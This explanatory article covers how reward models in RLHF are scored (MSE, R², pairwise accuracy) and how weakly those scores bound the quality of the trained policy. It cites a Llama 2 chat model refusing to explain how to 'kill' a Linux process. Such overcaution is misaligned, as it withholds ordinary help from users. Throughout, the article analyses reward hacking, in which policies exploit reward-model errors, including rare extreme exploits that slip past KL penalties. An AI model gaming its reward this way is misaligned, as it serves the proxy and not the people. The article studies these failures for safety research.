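# Reward model accuracy metrics and policy quality in reinforcement learning from human feedback

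## How are reward models and the policies trained on them measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It suits tasks where most people can tell a better response from a worse one but nobody can write down what makes a response good. Developers collect human judgments of a model's responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of "post-training", the set of methods that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

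Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts human judgments held out from its training. Users, however, interact only with the language model trained with it, and a high score for the reward model does not guarantee good responses from that language model. How closely the two are related depends on what each measurement captures.

### The two stages

The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to gather pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses yields 36 of them. The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons. The reward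 model is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

The second stage needed prompts, about 31,000 of them, but no new human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this role researchers call the language model the policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training aims to maximize

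$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score $\hat r$ that the reward model gives to the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy matches its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the policy moves away from it. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, the policy may move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

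The objective has an exact solution, which the survey also gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves this policy unchanged. Doubling the gaps between scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Training only approximates this policy, because there are too many possible responses to sum over.

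In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the responses with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO doesn't need the extra model that the older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses to estimate the expected score. In best-of-N sampling, the policy draws N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward model score, without training the policy. Lambert notes that researchers often use best-of-N sampling as a baseline for RLHF. It also lets them examine the reward model's choices without the complications of a training run.

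### Fitting to comparisons and fitting to ratings

Most reward models learn from comparisons like those for InstructGPT. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

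Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected. Because this loss depends only on the difference between scores, the comparisons don't determine the scale's zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting their scores so that the labelers' own written responses averaged zero.

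Other reward models learn from ratings of single responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, work this way on three public datasets. They convert each rating to 1 or 0 according to whether it lies above or below the mean, deliberately flip some of the training labels, and fit models to the result. A model of this kind minimizes either the squared error $(\hat r - r)^2$ or the cross-entropy

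$$-\big[r \log \hat r + (1-r)\log(1-\hat r)\big],$$

where $r$ is the label and $\hat r$ a prediction between 0 and 1. With labels of 0 and 1, both losses are lowest on average when the model predicts the probability that the label is 1.

The choice of data limits the choice of metric. A rating model's output is on the same scale as its labels, so its error is the difference between them. A comparison model makes the same prediction whether it scores two responses 7.3 and 6.1 or −2.0 and −3.2, so the error of a single score can't be measured until someone fixes a scale. This is one reason why work on comparisons reports ranking accuracy and work on ratings reports squared error.

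### The metrics for reward models

Let $r_i$ be the true reward of test response $i$, $\hat r_i$ the prediction, $\bar r$ the mean true reward and $n$ the number of test responses. The four error metrics are the mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the share of variance explained (R²):

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat r_i - r_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

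$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat r_i - r_i|, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat r_i - r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}.$$

On any one test set, MSE, RMSE and R² always rank models in the same order, because each can be calculated from the others. R² also provides a reference point, since a model that always predicts the average scores zero. Raw percentages need a reference point too. Viola (2026) notes in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

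MAE can rank models differently from the other three metrics, especially on labels of 0 and 1, because overconfident predictions can lower it. Suppose 70% of the responses of some kind are good. A model that predicts 0.7 for all of them has an MAE of 0.42 and an MSE of 0.21. A model that predicts 1 for all of them has a lower MAE, 0.30, but a higher MSE, also 0.30.

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of scores and looks at order only. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the probability, over pairs of responses to the same prompt, that the predicted difference has the same sign as the true one:

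$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y'))\big],$$

with $r^*$ for the true reward. Random guessing gets 50% when there are no ties. The practical ceiling lies well under 100%, since the labels come from people who disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on the labelers whose judgments they had learned from and 69.6% on labelers they had not.

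A reward model with lower error does not always order responses better. For example, suppose two reward models, A and B, score four responses to one prompt, two good (label 1) and two bad (label 0).

| | True label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Response 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Response 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Response 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| **MSE** | | 0.160 | 0.138 |
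| **RMSE** | | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| **MAE** | | 0.400 | 0.263 |
| **R²** | | 0.360 | 0.448 |
| **Mixed pairs in the right order** | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Model B wins on all four error metrics. It is exactly right about the first two responses, and that more than pays for its large errors on the last two. But it puts response 4, a bad one, above response 3, a good one. Model A misses every label by 0.4 and still scores both good responses above both bad ones. (The count covers only pairs with one good and one bad response, since the other two pairs have no right order.)

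### What counts as a good policy

For the policy, the most direct measure is its expected true reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,r^*(x,y),$$

the average quality of what it actually writes. Nobody has access to $r^*$ for human preferences at large. Experimenters therefore often appoint a stand-in, a "gold" reward model whose scores they treat as the truth, and measure the policy against that.

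Regret is the shortfall from the best result available, $J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - J(\pi)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the best policy under the same constraints, such as the same KL penalty or number of draws. In the example, suppose the starting policy gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.5. Best-of-2 sampling with model A raises this to 0.75, the same as selecting with the true labels, so A's regret is zero. Model B raises it to only 0.625, a regret of 0.125, because B picks the wrong response when the two draws are responses 3 and 4.

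Training under the KL penalty reverses the result. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution has an expected true reward of 0.88 under A and 0.99 under B, because B scores response 1 far above the other responses. Shrinking B's scores to the same spread as A's lowers the expected true reward of its policy to 0.79. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how the policy uses the scores, and in particular on their scale, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

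Some researchers also calculate regret for the choice of a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trains a policy on each of a set of reward models and records how much the true reward rises. The regret of choosing the most accurate model is $100\,(R_{\mathrm{best}} - R_{\mathrm{chosen}})/R_{\mathrm{best}}$, where $R_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the largest rise under any model and $R_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ is the rise under the most accurate one. If the true reward rises by 0.5 under the best model and by 0.4 under the most accurate one, the regret is 20%.

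Viola bounds the worst-case regret possible at a given level of agreement. With five candidates per task, pairwise accuracy must reach 99.5% to guarantee that the top-scored candidate is within five points of the best on a hundred-point scale, averaged over tasks. An accuracy of 70% guarantees nothing. The bound covers every possible evaluator with a given accuracy, so the usual regret may be much smaller, but accuracy alone is not enough to establish that.

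Outside controlled experiments, the common measure is the win rate: how often judges prefer the policy's response to a rival's. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\,P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

Win rate needs no reward scale, but it depends heavily on the model used for comparison. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also had labelers rate responses from 1 to 7. To save money and time, many later studies replace the human judge with a language model, which introduces that model's errors.

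Benchmark scores measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. Pan and colleagues train policies with GRPO and have the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge how safe their responses are on three safety benchmarks. A benchmark tests only what its designers included, and its scores can fall while the win rate rises. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, but RLHF training had made it worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the team mixed some of the original pretraining data into the second stage. "A better policy" can therefore mean different things in two papers that both report an improvement.

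### Fitted for one thing, used for another

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gave an early description of the problem under the name "objective mismatch". The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then uses those predictions to plan. In that setting, the model that predicts best on average may not lead to the best plans.

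"The Alignment Ceiling" argues that RLHF has three loosely connected parts, where model-based reinforcement learning has two: training the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the final model. Developers measure the reward model by how often it agrees with held-out preferences, typically 60–75% of the time. They then train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and take a rising score as a sign of progress. Finally, they evaluate the policy with different tests. Each step can go well by its own measure while the finished model disappoints. One of the paper's examples is a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because the word is also associated with violence.

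Their position paper shows that the link between these measures is assumed, but does less to measure how weak the link is. The differences it identifies are real. A test metric averages over a fixed set of responses, whereas training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. The responses also change during training. Razin and colleagues point out that the reward model then scores only what the current policy writes, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading. They also cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger policies.

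Developers can narrow the second gap by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop as part of their method, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

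## What does a low mean squared error guarantee about the policy?

MSE counts errors of the same size equally, but their effects on the policy can range from nothing to determining most of what it writes. A policy can therefore be very bad even when the MSE is low, and a high MSE can be harmless. The guarantee that a low MSE does provide weakens as the policy moves away from the responses in the test data.

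### Errors that leave the policy unchanged

Suppose a reward model scores every response exactly 0.5 too high. Its MSE is 0.25, but training under a KL penalty still leads to the policy that the true rewards would have produced. The extra 0.5 multiplies every response's weight in the exact solution by the same factor, $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Best-of-N sampling is also unaffected because the same response still has the highest score, and so is GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean score. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since these methods compare only responses to the same prompt.

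A very different reward model, one that predicts 0.5 for every response, also has an MSE of 0.25 on labels of 0 and 1. It gives every response the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty is the starting policy.

To separate harmless errors from the rest, write $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the error. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = (\mathbb{E}[e])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e),$$

and only the variance can change the policy. Theorists often work with this part alone. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure the error in the difference between two responses' scores, so that any constant drops out. When both responses come independently from the same distribution, the mean square of that error is twice the variance. Developers could likewise subtract each prompt's average error before reporting an MSE, but they would need several rated responses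 per prompt.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose the starting policy gives 1,000 responses to a prompt with equal probability. For 999 of them, the true and predicted rewards are both 0.5. The last response has a true reward of 0, but its predicted reward is 1. Its squared error is 1, so the MSE is 1/1,000 = 0.001.

Under a KL penalty, each of the 999 responses gets a weight proportional to $e^{0.5/\beta}$ and the bad one gets $e^{1/\beta}$. The bad response's share of the trained policy is therefore

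$$\frac{e^{0.5/\beta}}{999 + e^{0.5/\beta}}.$$

| | Share of the bad response | Expected predicted reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.2% | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 13% | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 96% | 0.978 | 0.022 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the policy from slightly worse than its starting point to almost worthless, while the predicted reward nearly doubles. The reward model and its MSE are the same in every row.

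A high R² doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In this example, R² would reveal the problem, because the true rewards vary so little that even a small MSE is large by comparison, and R² is about −3. But suppose 500 of the other responses have a true reward of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the reward model predicts this correctly. The MSE is still 0.001 and R² rises to 0.975, yet at $\beta = 0.05$ the bad response gets 98% of the probability.

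The direction of the error matters too. If the last response had a true reward of 1 and a predicted reward of 0, the MSE would again be 0.001. The policy would miss an excellent response but would still earn a true reward near 0.5. Missing a good response can't make the policy much worse than it was at the start, but overrating a bad one can, because training pushes the policy toward responses with high predicted rewards.

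### A bound that grows with the distance from the data

How wrong can the reward model be about the policy as a whole? Let $D$ be the distribution of responses in the test data, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected reward according to the reward model. An average over the policy's responses equals an average over the data in which each response counts in proportion to $\pi/D$, as long as the data include everything the policy might write. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the average of a product:

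$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| = \Big|\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\frac{\pi}{D}\,e\Big]\Big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{D}\Big)^2\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D)}\;\times\mathrm{RMSE}.$$

Here $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,D) = \mathbb{E}_D[(\pi/D - 1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Some papers, including the one by Huang, Zhan and colleagues, define it as half this amount. The divergence is zero when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the data, and the RMSE then bounds the error directly. The factor in front of the RMSE grows as the policy moves away from the data distribution. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves such a bound and describes the divergence term as an "amplification factor" for the reward model's error.

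Turning this into a bound on regret means using it twice. Suppose training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest predicted reward among those allowed, such as those within some distance of the starting policy. The best allowed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ then has a predicted reward no higher than $\hat\pi$'s, which gives

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

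The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the trained one. The divergence bound applies to both brackets.

In the example with 1,000 responses, the bound is almost exact. The RMSE is 0.032. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 4.2, so the bound is 0.132, and the reward model overrates the policy by 0.129. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 30, and both the bound and the actual error are about 0.96. So the inequality can't be tightened without further assumptions about where the errors are.

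For best-of-N sampling the factor has a simple form. Assume that the test data come from the starting policy and that no two responses have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below response $y$. If $y$ is one of the N draws, it wins when the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N u^{N-1}$. Since $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1,

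$$1+\chi^2 = \int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the divergence is at most this large under weaker conditions, which allow responses to share a score. So the factor is at most $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, or roughly $\sqrt{N/2}$ when N is large. The table applies this bound to a reward model with an MSE of 0.063 on rewards between 0 and 1.

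| N | Factor | Bound with an MSE of 0.063 | MSE needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 0.38 | 0.0044 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.72 | 0.0012 |
| 64 | 5.68 | 1.43 | 0.0003 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 2.84 | 0.00008 |

With an MSE of 0.063 and 16 draws, the reward model could still overrate the selected responses by as much as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regret bound is up to twice that, which is more than the whole scale and so doesn't restrict the regret. With 64 draws, even the bound on the overrating is larger than the scale.

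A cleverer way of using the reward model can't fully solve this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, for a given MSE and any method of choosing responses, there is a case in which regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C \times \mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $C$ limits how large $1+\chi^2$ can be for the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. For best-of-N they find two opposing effects. More draws make it more likely that a good response is among the candidates, but the possible harm from reward model errors grows like $\sqrt{N \times \mathrm{MSE}}$. Even with the ideal N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only with the cube root of MSE. Their alternative method, which penalizes chi-squared divergence, achieves a square root. Cutting MSE tenfold therefore reduces the guaranteed regret by a factor of about 2.2 for best-of-N and 3.2 for the alternative,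 ignoring a logarithmic term.

Better rates are possible with stronger assumptions. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers regret on the full training objective, including the KL penalty. In the notation used here, its bound is

$$\frac{C'}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(e),$$

where $C'$ measures how well the data cover a range of policies between the one that the reward model produces and the one that the true rewards would produce. Halving the variance of the error halves this bound, provided that coverage stays the same. But $C'$ can be arbitrarily large, and a smaller $\beta$ increases $1/\beta$ while usually making coverage worse.

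### Is there an MSE that is always low enough?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) shows that, for a given data distribution that covers everything the policy could do, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model can reach that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

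They prove this for agents that take a series of actions, but the reasoning is shorter for single responses. A response with probability $p$ in the data and score error $e$ adds $p\,e^2$ to the MSE, so its error can be at most $\mathrm{RMSE}/\sqrt{p}$. If every response has at least probability $p_{\min}$, no score is off by more than $\mathrm{RMSE}/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, and regret is at most twice that. For this bound to guarantee regret below 0.1 with 1,000 equally likely responses, the MSE must be below 0.0000025, which is 400 times lower than in the example above.

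Real language models have far more than 1,000 possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. The same calculation then requires an MSE below about $10^{-472}$, so the guarantee is true but unusable in practice.

To show the negative result, we fix an error level $\varepsilon$, pick any policy that writes only bad responses, and choose a data distribution in which those responses have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. A reward model can give all of them a score of 1 instead of 0 and still have an MSE below $\varepsilon$, and training without a penalty will then move to the bad policy. Such data are not unusual, because responses sampled from a decent starting policy include few terrible ones, so a reward model's mistakes about them barely affect its test error.

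Collecting different data may not help, because there are many ways for a response to be bad. Suppose there are more than $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no responses in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one has a share below $\varepsilon$. For example, if there are 1,001 distinct kinds of bad response, an MSE of 0.001 can't rule out a bad policy under any data distribution.

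Fluri and colleagues show that the same problem remains with regularization, including the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from favoring a response that was rare at the start, so a mistaken score has to be higher to have the same effect, though not by much. If a bad response has a starting probability of $p$, its score must exceed that of the other responses by about $\beta\log(1/p)$ for the trained policy to give it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a probability of one in a million, the required gap is 1.38. If all other responses correctly score 0.5 and the bad one has a true reward of 0, the MSE is 0.0000035. As $p$ falls further, the necessary score rises only logarithmically, and the response's contribution to the MSE goes to zero.

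This construction relies on a score of 1.88, although true rewards never exceed 1, so a reward model with outputs limited to between 0 and 1 couldn't produce it. Such a model could score the bad response at most 0.5 above the others, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the response's odds by at most 148 and keeps its probability below 0.02%. Limiting the output therefore protects against very rare bad responses, but not against moderately rare ones like the one in a thousand. Models fitted to ratings often have limited outputs, but those fitted to comparisons usually don't. Mroueh points out that the final layer of a model fitted to comparisons can return any number.

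### Why a KL penalty can miss large errors

The divergence bound depends on chi-squared divergence, but standard training penalizes KL divergence. KL averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. A policy that makes a few rare responses much more common can therefore have a small KL divergence and a large chi-squared divergence. In the example with 1,000 responses, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 16.5.

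Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an extreme case of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error. The predicted reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that the starting policy scores above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that in this case there are policies with an arbitrarily high predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and not from the true reward, those policies are no better than the starting policy.

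Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, and with probability $1/t$ it gives a response that scores above $t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average score. If the starting policy exceeds $t$ with probability $q$, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac1t \log\frac{1/t}{q}.$$

If $q = t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence is about 0.014 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the policy can get its extra reward with almost no KL divergence by making the exploit rarer and more extreme. If instead $q = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence stays close to 1 however large $t$ becomes. A chi-squared penalty would rule out the heavy-tailed policies, because their chi-squared divergence is roughly 1,000 at the smaller $t$ and 1,000,000 at the larger. A low MSE would not rule them out, because a tail of $t^{-3}$ has finite variance and an error with such a tail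 can have any MSE, however small.

If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. Those errors average zero at every level of quality. But selecting for ever higher scores eventually favors middling responses, because only they can be overrated enough, and average quality falls back to where it began.

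The KL penalty can also fail without heavy tails. In "Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization", Huang and colleagues describe a prompt with four possible responses. One is a safe choice with a true reward of ½, which the starting policy gives half the time. Two are rare, each with a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. One of these has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The fourth response also has a reward of 0 and takes up the remaining probability. There is a substantial chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the data don't show which of the two is good. If the reward model swaps their rewards, its MSE is $1/n$, which goes to zero as the data grow. Yet for any $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, the policy gives the bad rare response so much probability that the policy remains clearly worse than the safe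 choice, no matter how large $n$ is. A larger $\beta$ can help in this example, but the same paper gives a more elaborate one in which the penalty fails for every $\beta$.

### Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead

If chi-squared divergence controls how far errors carry over to the policy, training can penalize it directly. Huang and colleagues give the exact solution in "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?":

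$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score, not exponentially. In the example with 1,000 responses, the bad response reaches half the probability at $\beta = 0.072$ under the KL penalty, but only at $\beta = 0.001$ under this one. The protection has a price: a rare response that truly deserved its high score would get just as little extra probability.

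Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related guarantee from correlation, which ignores both shifts and changes of scale. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between predicted and true reward on the starting policy's responses. Let $\Delta\hat J$ and $\Delta J$ be the policy's gains in predicted and true reward over the starting policy, each in standard deviations. Then

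$$\Delta J \ge \frac1\rho\Big(\Delta\hat J - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big).$$

A positive right-hand side proves that the policy has improved, though the theorem doesn't promise that any policy will achieve this.

They also tested the penalties using a large reward model as the gold reward model and a smaller one for training. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best setting of the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared setting to 16.94. The drop without a penalty is strong evidence that some penalty is necessary. The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is weak, because the gap between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds.

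### How close practice comes to the worst case

The worst cases require errors to be concentrated on the outputs the policy is moving toward, whereas ordinary errors are more scattered. If predicted and true rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, best-of-16 raises the true reward by 1.41 standard deviations on average, but the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues is only 0.19. At a correlation of 0.7, no gain is guaranteed, although the actual average gain is still 1.24.

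Policies can also perform much better in experiments than the bounds guarantee. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-N with 8,192 draws to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. At that N, the factor in the divergence bound is 64, so the bound guarantees nothing unless MSE is below about 0.00024. Three of the reward models still improved accuracy, by 4% to 13% relative to the starting policy, while the fourth and smallest lowered it by 6%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on squared error may be conservative.

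Researchers have not found clear signs of naturally heavy tails either. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. But their search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and stronger attacks may do better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports heavy tails that arise from exploiting the reward model. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while penalties from the Rényi family, which includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared, kept it steadier.

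Still, it is too optimistic to assume that errors are scattered, because training selects for responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to selective inference in statistics, where researchers use the same data to choose a result and to estimate it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the exploitation of reward errors a common problem. Its method steers training toward regions where small changes to the policy have less effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments.

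Light tails do not explain why other researchers have seen true reward fall during training. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. MSE measures how large the errors are on average, but not whether they favor bad responses.

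## How well does ranking accuracy predict the trained policy?

Most reward model benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, and developers often use it to choose between reward models. Since 2022, researchers have found that more accurate reward models usually lead to better policies if the reward models differ only in how noisy their training labels were. But accuracy is a poor guide to which reward model will produce the best policy when the reward models come from different developers.

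### Replacing people with a gold reward model

To test a link between accuracy and policy quality, researchers must know the true reward of many policies, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense with a design that most later studies have copied:

1. Choose a gold reward model, whose scores stand in for the true reward.
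2. Have a language model write pairs of responses, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train other reward models, called proxies, on these labels.
4. Optimize a policy against each proxy, with best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the policy's responses with the gold reward model.

Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons, with another 10,000 held out for testing. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and that a small proxy has the same difficulty with a large gold model.

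The design has two main weaknesses. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may share mistakes with the gold model that it would not share with people. The design also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when a labeler prefers a response that only looks correct.

### Predicted reward rises while true reward falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10.0 for 60,000. As $d$ grew, the proxy's score kept rising, roughly in a straight line. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimization, and two formulas describe the gold curves well:

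$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, $\alpha$ controls the early rise, and $\beta$ controls the later decline. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

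Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so two policies with the same divergence can have been optimized by very different amounts. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

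They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They describe their best-of-1,000 results as "weak evidence" for this. All of these proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold labels.

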